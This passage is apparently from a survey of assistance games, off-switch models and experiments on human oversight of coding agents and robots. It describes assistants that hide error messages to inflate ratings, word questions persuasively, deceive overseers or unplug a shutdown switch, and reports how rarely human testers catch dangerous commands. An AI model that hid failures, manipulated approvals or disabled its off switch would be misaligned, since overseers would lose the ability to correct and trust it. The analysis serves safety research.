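With four products hidden, the payoff averages 1.21 whoever is choosing, since only one product is left. With nothing hidden, it averages 1.00 for a human who chooses at random and 1.33 for one who always picks the best visible attribute. An assistant that mistook a careful person for a random one would hide four products and lower the payoff from 1.33 to 1.21. It would also be unlikely to discover its mistake, because a human with one option gives no evidence of being good at choosing.

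The human in this game, Alice, always makes the final choice, so an observer who checked only whether the assistant deferred would see nothing wrong. But making the binding choice protects Alice only if she can see enough of the options to choose well.

### Training on what people can see

An assistant may also hide things because its training rewarded it for doing so. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback when the raters see only part of the outcome. The standard method treats their ratings as if they had seen everything, so it trains the model to produce results that look good to the raters.

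In their main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics chip and may then try to install CUDA. The rater sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts a further *r*. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

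Suppose *r* is 1, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The rater then values a silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, while an honest error message reveals an outcome worth −4.

| Assistant's policy | True value | Value as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
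| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on these ratings selects the policy that hides errors, even though it is worse than the honest one. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it makes people overestimate its results more and looks better to them. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

Raters can prevent this problem by being suspicious enough. The assistant reports errors if raters think a silent log has more than a 5/(5 + *r*) chance of hiding a failure, which is 83% here. But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and raters put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but this leaves a silent log that raters value at −4.4. Trying CUDA and reporting any failure is worth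 −2.5 on average, and raters value it correctly. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message proves that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where a policy sacrifices real value to stop people underestimating it.

They prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever training on partial observations selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, at least when each state always produces the same observation. The proof compares that policy with a truly optimal one that the training would have rejected.

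An assistance game can reverse the incentive to hide errors. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where logging is switched off. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and the pair earns 0. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation has worked, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log will show if the installation failed.

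The two assistants benefit in different ways from controlling what the human sees. One removes incompatible versions from a list and benefits because the user's software then works, while the other hides an error message and benefits only because the rater doesn't know about the failure. A designer could therefore ask whether an assistant would still hide something if the human's opinion of the assistant didn't affect its reward.

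Training can also account for the raters' limited view. If developers know what raters believe after seeing each log, they can look for a reward function that explains the ratings given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, successful installations look the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from any number of ratings how raters value each kind of installation. The method also requires an accurate model of the raters' beliefs, though small errors in the model do little harm if the ratings would otherwise be enough to determine what the raters value.

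These results assume that what people observe depends only on the state of the world. They don't cover an assistant that describes the outcomes of its own actions, such as one that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist. Most chatbot users depend on what the chatbot tells them about its work, so the analysis probably understates the problem.

### The human as the one who sends messages

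Game theorists usually study misleading messages with *signalling games*, in which a sender who has private information sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. Benavoli and colleagues recast the off-switch game in this form, with the human as the sender. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Chance picks the human's tastes and the random errors in her choices.
2. She sends the assistant a list of choices. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter.
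3. The assistant uses the list to update its beliefs about her tastes.
4. It serves a new recipe, keeps her old favourite, or defers to her.
5. If it defers, she picks one of the two, possibly by mistake.

The assistant starts with a belief about U in the original game, whereas in this model its uncertainty comes from having only a limited number of the human's choices to learn from. Those choices show how she ranks the recipes but never determine exactly how strong her preferences are, and Δ depends on both.

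The result that the human has no incentive to lie is about her messages to the assistant. The assistant in this game has no private facts and can't describe the recipe misleadingly, so the result doesn't show that an assistant would be honest.

### Framing, deception and impostors

The models cover the four sources of error to very different degrees.

| Source of error | Do the models cover it? |
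|---|---|
| The human lacks a fact that the assistant has | Yes, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, and the work of Emmons and colleagues |
| The assistant words its question to get a yes | Only if the wording changes how much she learns |
| The assistant deliberately deceives her | Partly. Lang and colleagues show how training can produce deceptive behaviour, but a shared payoff rules out conflicting goals |
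| A third party deceives her or answers for her | No |

The wording of a question can change the answer without changing the facts. "Delete these old files?" and "Free up two gigabytes by deleting these old files?" may be equally informative to someone who can see the file sizes, so neither counts as interference, but the second may get more approvals. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that Alice allows 80% of harmless deletions and stops 80% of harmful ones when asked plainly about the first folder, and that the more persuasive wording changes these figures to 98% and 60%. The value of asking then rises from 5.6 to 6.24, so an assistant that maximises the shared payoff will choose the persuasive wording, even though Alice will lose a folder she needs in 8% of cases instead of 4%.

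That choice is right only if she really needs 20% of such folders. If she needs half of them, the plain question is worth 2 and the persuasive one 0.9. The assistant's mistaken belief would then affect how it words the question as well as whether it asks, and would weaken the veto that should have corrected the mistake. An assistant trained to get approvals would prefer the persuasive wording in both cases.

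An assistant may also deceive the human deliberately. The off-switch game assumes that the assistant does exactly what it proposed. Suppose instead that it wants to delete every folder and can convince Alice that each one is clutter. She approves everything, so proposing a deletion is worth as much to her as deleting without asking, and Δ is zero. Her off switch still works, but she never sees a reason to use it. Even *vigilance* doesn't protect her if she relies on false descriptions to decide whether to request shutdown. Such an assistant loses nothing by asking, so its asking is no evidence that it shares her goals.

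All these games have only two players, and Emmons and colleagues list games with several humans and assistants as future work. A simple extension adds an impostor who, with probability ε, answers in Alice's place and always gives the harmful answer, approving the deletion of folders she needs and refusing to let the rest be deleted. Then Δ = 4 − 12ε, the same as if her accuracy were 1 − ε, and deferring is worthwhile as long as ε is below one-third.

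A real attacker would choose which questions to answer. An attacker who intercepted only the requests about folders Alice needs, and approved them all, could reduce Δ to zero while Alice answered the other 80% of requests. If the assistant assumed every reply came from her, it would still calculate a Δ of 4 and keep deferring.

An assistant that thought an impostor might be answering would have a reason to check who was. If 10% of replies came from the indiscriminate saboteur, asking would be worth 6.8 instead of 8, so a reliable identity check would be worth up to 1.2 per question. The check would not help if Alice herself had read a forged email saying that the project was over. Her answer would be genuine and sensible given what she believed, and the assistant could catch the mistake only by checking whether the project was over.

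## What do experiments show about people answering and AI agents asking?

So far, the numbers for Alice's availability, response time and accuracy, and for the burden of asking her, have mostly been invented. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some real measurements, mainly of programmers who supervise coding agents. These studies test Theorem 1's premises about people. Whether the agents ask useful questions doesn't confirm or refute the theorem itself, because they run on language models, which developers don't currently train to play assistance games.

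### How often people catch a bad action

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure measures how accurately users judge the requests, since someone who refused 3% of them at random would also approve 97%.

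To measure accuracy, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

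The experiment didn't measure how often people wrongly refuse good actions, but the 97% approval rate suggests they do so no more than about 3% of the time. The table applies these rates to the first folder, which Alice needs with probability 20%.

| Point in the session | Dangerous commands refused | Δ if she wrongly refuses 3% of good actions | Δ if she refuses no good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
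| Early | 17% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Average | 13.6% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| After 50 requests | 5% | −0.04 | 0.20 |

With a perfect human, the incentive Δ was 4. People as inattentive as these testers would remove most of it, and a question that reduced the payoff by 1 would never be worth asking.

Most commands are much safer than deleting that folder. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people wrongly refuse 3% of the others. Asking is then better than acting alone only if a dangerous command does at least 220 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. After 50 requests, the required ratio rises to 600. Wiping a company's database could easily do that much harm, but an error the user can undo would not. The calculation somewhat understates the value of human review because it treats a refused command as a complete loss, when the agent can often find another way to do the job.

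The testers may have been less careful than real users, since their own projects weren't at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated checker by default. The checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers' mistakes overlapped with the checker's. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. A person who reviews only what an automated check has already passed may therefore catch less than the 13.6% average.

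Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. In addition, a language model graded the harm.

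Claude Code users approve plans for whole tasks less readily, rejecting 39% of them. A user may reject a good plan just because they want something different, but the rate suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to the hundredth shell command. People in Recchia and colleagues' experiment also caught 38% of a chatbot's wrong answers, nearly three times the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands.

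### When people stop answering

Many users make themselves unavailable on purpose. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. These users have consented in advance, so their silence about a particular command isn't evidence that it is safe.

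Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for trouble.

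That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of oversight. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who interrupts for these reasons could still miss a quick, confident mistake, as the supervisors in *Q-OIL* might. Watching also gets harder as agents work longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

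People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. These shares are a model's estimates based on individual actions, and they exclude any checks the companies carried out later.

Studies of code review show what happens over a longer period when people receive more requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. The monthly number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average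 load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Review of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The total amount of careful attention appeared almost fixed, so the probability of a considered answer fell as the number of requests rose. The simple models treat this probability, α, as a constant.

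Part of the decline occurred because the company began to let automated reviewers approve some changes. He and colleagues also found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although developers would not have reversed changes whose faults they hadn't noticed.

In the same study, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This measure starts at the first review, so it doesn't include the wait for a first reply. If each minute of waiting does the same harm, a 20% longer wait needs a 20% larger benefit to justify it.

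### How many requests an agent generates

A single question may be a small burden, but an agent that needs permission for ordinary work can ask a great many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person.

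OpenAI instead gave the 720 requests to a second AI agent, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer approach four times and asked the user three times. If each interruption reduced the payoff by 0.1, manual approval would reduce it by 72 and this arrangement by 0.3, not counting the second agent's mistakes. Fewer requests might also keep people more alert, though the three that still reach the user are likely to be harder than average.

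### Do agents ask when a task is unclear?

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. According to Anthropic, 35% of Claude's stops are to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Usage records can't show whether it is, because they don't show which tasks needed a question.

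Researchers can test whether an AI agent asks for help when it needs to by removing information from a task. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) contains programming and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, which an agent discovers only as it works. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that address a real problem and the share of the problems that it asks about. If 4 of an agent's 10 questions each address a different one of 5 problems, the shares are 40% and 80%, and the score is 53%. An agent therefore lowers its score by asking unnecessary questions or by guessing instead of asking.

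When the leading models of early 2026 had to decide whether to ask questions, they recovered only a fraction of the performance they achieved with full information. After training, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other. Poor questioning is therefore at least partly due to how developers train their models.

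The agent's instructions also affect what a test measures. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear programming problems in vague terms and tells the agent to ask whenever a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details. This tests whether an agent can find the right question when told to look for one, which is easier than noticing unprompted that it needs to ask.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested what happens when the human answers questions at first and then becomes unavailable. They built 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but must then build the software without further replies. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants.

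GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models. It scored 87.5% on understanding the client, but its software passed all the tests in only 67 of the 100 tasks. The other models' software did so in 39 to 63 tasks. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to deliver more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. That doesn't prove that better questions caused the success, because a more capable model may be better at both asking questions and writing software. GPT-6 Astra's results do show that an agent can have most of the answers it needs and still deliver software that fails some of the tests.

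Asking everything at the start works for many projects but not all. In the real conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, perhaps because clients hadn't thought of them yet. The simulated client is given every requirement at the start, so it is easier to question than a real one.

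The human's replies are also more accurate, because another AI agent checks each one before the coding agent sees it. Li and colleagues therefore test a planned loss of availability, with the human's accuracy held near 100%. The experiment by Gulati and colleagues, in which a missing fact arrived partway through a task, comes closest to testing slow answers. Neither experiment shows whether an agent would notice that a client was wrong.

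### Charging for each question

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated household robot to decide when a question is worth the interruption. The robot helps a simulated person 12 times a day over several days. It sees only part of what the person is doing but remembers earlier days. Before acting, it can ask what the person's goal is or which specific task needs doing.

The main version of the robot learns from the following rewards, where *c* is the price of a question:

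| | The robot needed to ask | The robot didn't need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Robot acts without asking | −1 | 1 |

Write *p* for the probability that the robot needs to ask. Asking is worth *p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c*, and acting is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. The robot should therefore ask when

*p* > (1 + *c*) / 3

If *c* is 0.2, the robot should ask only when *p* is above 40%. Even if questions are free, *p* must be above one-third. In an assistance game, by contrast, a free question to someone who always answers correctly never lowers the payoff.

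The difference comes from the top right cell. After an unnecessary question, the robot can still give the right help, so the payoff it shares with the person should be 1 − *c*, not −*c*. With that correction, asking is always worth 1 − *c*, and the threshold falls to *c*/2, or 10% in the example. PACT's reward therefore discourages questions much more than the stated penalty does.

A second version of the robot avoids this problem by minimising the expected cost of its mistakes plus the cost of its questions, which is close to the cost rule for a single question. Both versions helped accurately while asking less often than a robot prompted only with examples, which asked the most. The two versions often asked many questions early and fewer later. The same pattern is expected in an assistance game, because Δ shrinks as the assistant learns what the person wants.

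The paper also proposes a measure of success:

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. If it asks at half the steps and its accuracy rises to 80%, its score falls to 0.8/1.5 = 0.53. One more question improves the score only if it raises expected successes by more than the current score. A better robot's question must therefore add more successes to improve its score, although nothing suggests that the interruption burdens its user more.

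These results cover only the burden of asking questions. The simulated people always reply, and the simulator gives the robot their true goal or task, so availability and accuracy are both 100%. The designers also chose the penalty for each question themselves, without measuring how much interruptions bother people.

### Asking people whose help varies

Help can be useless or harmful if the person misunderstands the problem. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, accounted for this when training a robot that explores unfamiliar terrain and sometimes gets stuck. A remote operator can guide it by marking a point on a map. The robot's training, on 134 recorded episodes in a simulator, included learning to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after human help. Δ compares these two quantities.

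The researchers also estimated the difference directly by replaying 40 situations in the simulator, once with a simulated operator's help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is unusually close to a measurement of Δ, but the operators responded immediately and the estimate deducts nothing for their time.

Learning when to ask for help was especially useful with less skilled operators. Compared with a fixed rule, the learned policy raised the area explored per request from 8.3 to 21.1 square metres with simulated experts, and from 4.7 to 16.7 with simulated novices. Under the fixed rule, the robot asked for help if it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

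Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions, one without requests for help and one with each policy. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had identified objects correctly, so they couldn't watch the robot constantly.

| Average result | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests for help | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
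| Requests that led to useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from request to recovery | Not applicable | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

A request counted as successful only if the person responded and the robot then made progress. The success rate therefore combines availability with accuracy. A rate of 63% could mean that people answered 70% of requests and helped in 90% of those cases, or that they answered 90% and helped in 70%. Multiplying the averages gives about 8 successful requests per session under the fixed rule and 7 under the learned policy. Unsuccessful requests fell from about 9 to 4, so the learned policy interrupted people far less often while losing little useful help.

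The workload scores suggest that a question doesn't always add to a person's workload. People found supervision hardest when the robot never asked for help, because they had to keep checking whether it was stuck. A well-timed request saved them that effort. So *c* may be negative for someone who would otherwise be watching the robot, though it is probably positive for someone absorbed in unrelated work.

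Recovery time includes the person's response and the robot's return to useful exploration. The three-second difference was not statistically significant, and most participants were novices, so the study is better evidence about the number and usefulness of requests than about speed.

The robot's training also gives it little reason to learn who is available. It receives a reward of 1 for asking for help at the right time, even if nobody responds and it remains stuck. A robot trained this way could keep calling an empty control room. This problem never appeared in simulation because the simulated operators always answered.

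### An assistant trained on an assistance game

Of these experiments, only the Minecraft one by Laidlaw and colleagues had an assistant that learned by solving an assistance game. The human and the assistant both gained 1 point for each correct change to the house and lost 1 for each incorrect change. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly. Most of its early guesses about the house were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

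In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts what the human will do next and which changes will earn a reward, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible moves. The researchers tested the assistant in 1,000 episodes, with houses it hadn't seen in training and a simulated human that imitated real players.

| | Human actions | Share of the house completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 200 | 71% |
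| With the best standard algorithm | 191 | 74% |
| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% |

Real players rated the assistant considerably more helpful than one trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. This supports the premise that a model of human behaviour can be accurate enough to train an assistant that helps real people. Laidlaw and colleagues also propose using assistance games to train language models, but Minecraft is a much simpler setting, where a computer can check the goal block by block.

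The experiment also doesn't test deference. The assistant can only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing, so it can't ask a question or propose an action, and the player has no off switch. The player is always present and corrects the assistant by changing the building. Mistakes are easy to reverse, so even an assistant that could ask for permission would rarely gain much by waiting for it.

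## Which designs depend less on a reliable human?

The people in these experiments were often inattentive or unavailable, and an assistant has little reason to defer to such a person. Some designs therefore make the assistant obey whether or not it expects to benefit. Others let it work with fewer human answers or learn more from each one. All of them still need a human at some point, and most have no rule for when nobody replies.

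### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider only the assistant's behaviour, not its motives. In their model, an AI system acts, the human may request shutdown, and the system then complies or doesn't. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. It might talk a user out of leaving, or close the conversation and open a new window.

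Write U for the human's utility and U_off for what it would be if the system shut down at that point. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the system, along with any helpers it has created, is certain to shut down if the human requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than U_off.
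- *Caution*: E[U_off] ≥ 0, so shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Together, these guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that, given what the human sees, shutting down is better than continuing. A vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, so she gets U_off.
2. Suppose that continuing is at least as good. If she lets the system continue, she expects at least as much as from U_off. If she shuts it down unnecessarily, she gets exactly U_off.
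3. In both cases she does at least as well as U_off on average, so E[U] ≥ E[U_off]. Caution adds that E[U_off] ≥ 0.

Caution rules out harm that vigilance and obedience alone would allow. Suppose Alice's assistant moves all her files into a store that only it can open. Letting it continue is now worth −10 to her, but shutting it down is worth −50. A vigilant Alice leaves it running, and the assistant remains obedient because she never orders it to shut down, yet she is worse off than if she had never used it.

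Vigilance is the hardest condition to meet. The expected utilities in its definition depend on what the system will actually do, so a human doesn't count as vigilant if the system has tricked her into leaving it on. A vigilant human must also never miss a case. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Alice did no better, and wrongly refused 3% of harmless deletions, an assistant that always proposed deleting the second folder would lose her about 3.8 each time.

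Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the system therefore needs constant supervision, which may be impractical. An absent human sends no request, so the system carries on, as under the consent rule. Their definitions would allow silence to count as a request to shut down, a remedy they don't discuss. Vigilance allows unnecessary requests, so Alice would count as vigilant even while she was away. But the assistant would then leave harmless work undone in her absence.

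Designers can't simply program the vigilance and caution conditions into a system, because both refer to the human's true utility. A designer who could write that utility down could tell the system to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

### Shutting down without being told

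Carey and Everitt define a *shutdown-aligned* system as an alternative to constant supervision. Such a system shuts down whenever that is the better option given the human's information, whether or not she asks. If the system is also cautious, the same proof works without a vigilant human, because the system shuts down without the request that step 1 relied on.

The difficulty is that the system has to know when to stop. Alice can see whether she needs a folder, and her assistant can't. It could shut down every time, which would make it shutdown-aligned but useless. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned system must rely on the human after all if four things are true:

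- it doesn't always shut down;
- its own decision settles whether it shuts down;
- it is cautious;
- whenever the human requests shutdown or isn't vigilant, the system can't rule out that shutting down is better.

Shutdown alignment reduces the need for supervision only in decisions that the system already understands. In other decisions, the system has to keep the human vigilant and obey her requests.

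An assistance-game agent can meet the definition, but Carey and Everitt's sufficient conditions are demanding. The agent must know the human's values exactly, know everything she has observed and control its own shutdown, and the human must never request shutdown needlessly.

Shutdown alignment also gives the human less control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down at the right times, so it is shutdown-aligned. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to them, while shutting it down would be worth 0. An obedient system that keeps the user vigilant would still be worth at least as much as shutting it down, as long as the change in what the user cares about doesn't make them less vigilant.

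### Hard-coded shutdown

The most direct way to get obedience is to make a shutdown order take effect whatever the assistant believes. In Carey's example, this protected the human from an assistant with a sign error. The switch works even when the human is mistaken, though she loses useful work whenever she presses it in error. Somebody still has to notice a problem and press the switch, and the assistant carries on until they do.

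An assistant that can't ignore the switch may still unplug it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which an AI earns nothing for a task if a human stops it. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the AI and unplugging the switch reduces its reward by 1. Unplugging then guarantees 9, so the AI does better by unplugging if the chance of an order to stop is above 10%.

Carey and Everitt add that "shut down" can be hard to define. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents.

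### Ranked objectives

Nayebi tries to remove the motive for disabling the switch by giving the assistant five objectives instead of one. It maximises a weighted sum, k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + k₃U₃ + k₄U₄ + k₅U₅, where:

- U₁ is 1 if the assistant waits for the human's decision, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
- U₂ is 0 if the assistant leaves the off switch as usable as it would have been had the assistant done nothing, and negative otherwise.
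- U₃ is 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ is 0 if the action leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and falls towards −1 as its side effects grow.
- U₅ is the value of the task, between −B and B.

The weights make this sum work like a ranking. Waiting instead of acting raises U₁ by 2. The assistant could gain at most 2 in truthfulness, 1 in low impact and 2B in task value by acting. Waiting therefore scores higher if 2k₁ > 2k₃ + k₄ + 2Bk₅, and Nayebi's first condition is this inequality divided by two. Similar conditions rank truthfulness above low impact, and low impact above the task. If task values run from −20 to 20 and the smallest side effect that matters lowers U₄ by 0.1, weights of 650, 430, 420, 410 and 1 satisfy all the conditions.

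These conditions don't depend on the human's accuracy or information. Giving her more facts therefore can't make the assistant defer less, although it can in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. But the guarantee that she benefits still requires both vigilance and caution.

The human in this game always replies, with either "on" or "off". If she didn't reply, the assistant would have to keep waiting, even in traffic, because acting and switching itself off both score −1 on the most important objective. The design also has no exemption for routine work, so it would have required approval for all 10,000 Codex actions in OpenAI's log, not just the 720 that needed permission.

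Nayebi also states a theorem for tasks with many rounds, but it applies only to assistants that give very little weight to future rounds. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + k₄ + Bk₅. One of these margins is smaller than k₄, and M is larger than 4k₄ because k₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. The requirement therefore implies that 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below one-ninth. Even with γ at 0.1, the bound on the probability of a failure multiplies small errors in the learned objectives by more than 11,000 after five rounds. The theorem's lower bound on the human's benefit can never be positive, so the one-round result is much stronger.

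Measuring the objectives is also a practical problem. Nayebi reports that existing tests of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and expects agents working for hours to need richer data.

### Goals that accept updates

An older idea, *utility indifference*, is to reward an AI system as much for shutting down as for carrying on. According to Carey and Everitt, such a system in effect plans as if a shutdown request will never come, so it has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working and may create helpers that don't shut down.

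Hudson's proposal has a similar aim but avoids some of these problems. It covers any *update* to an AI's goal, and treats shutdown as an update to the goal of stopping immediately. The first step is to let the AI reject updates for free. An AI that wants to keep its goal then has no reason to pay for any other way of blocking them, such as unplugging a switch. The second step gives it a new reward for each action:

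new reward = predicted value of the action if the AI rejected updates + δ if it accepts them

The prediction uses the original goal and covers the long term, but the AI maximises only its immediate reward. Since the prediction is the same whether the AI accepts or rejects updates, even a tiny bonus δ makes it accept them. The table applies this to the earlier example, where the human is certain to send an order to stop, with δ set to 0.1.

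| AI's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the AI leaves the switch alone and accepts the order. Hudson proves that, until an update arrives, the AI performs as well as it would have with its original goal. The proof holds even if the human is inaccurate and the AI is certain about what people want. It assumes that preventing updates is not itself part of the original goal. Blocking updates must also have some downside, or the AI will be indifferent to doing it.

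The transformation makes an AI accept corrections but doesn't make it ask for them. If Alice's assistant would have deleted the first folder without asking, it still will, though it keeps any reason its original goal gave it to ask her first. When nobody sends an update, it continues as before. Hudson notes that permanent damage may occur before a correction arrives, and that people may not know what to change if they can't understand the AI's work.

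Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, tiles on the way to a target could shut the agent down. The agent could disable any of these tiles, but was supposed to disable only those that sent illegitimate shutdown orders. It usually did so with the transformed goal and almost never with the alternatives, which included hard-coding it to accept legitimate orders. In the second, an agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision received an update telling it to pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, but a large reward for being updated also worked fairly well. The main fault of the large reward was that the agent often passed up ripe fruit beside it to go and get updated. These are very simple environments, and Hudson leaves tests on language models to future work.

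### Asking less often

The designs so far mostly protect a human's ability to stop an assistant. In another approach, the assistant learns from a mentor and asks for help less often as it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, focusing on mistakes that can't be undone.

In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound, so a 0.1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus its own.

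The agent never sees these probabilities, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that situations are points in an *n*-dimensional space, and that if the agent does in one situation what the mentor would do in another, the loss is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Their first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls towards zero, its regret can approach 1, the worst possible value, even with a perfect mentor. To prove this, they divide a line into sections, each with one safe action, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. Even if each question concerns a different section, the agent has to guess in the other 9,000 sections and chooses the wrong action in about 450,000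 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 1-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

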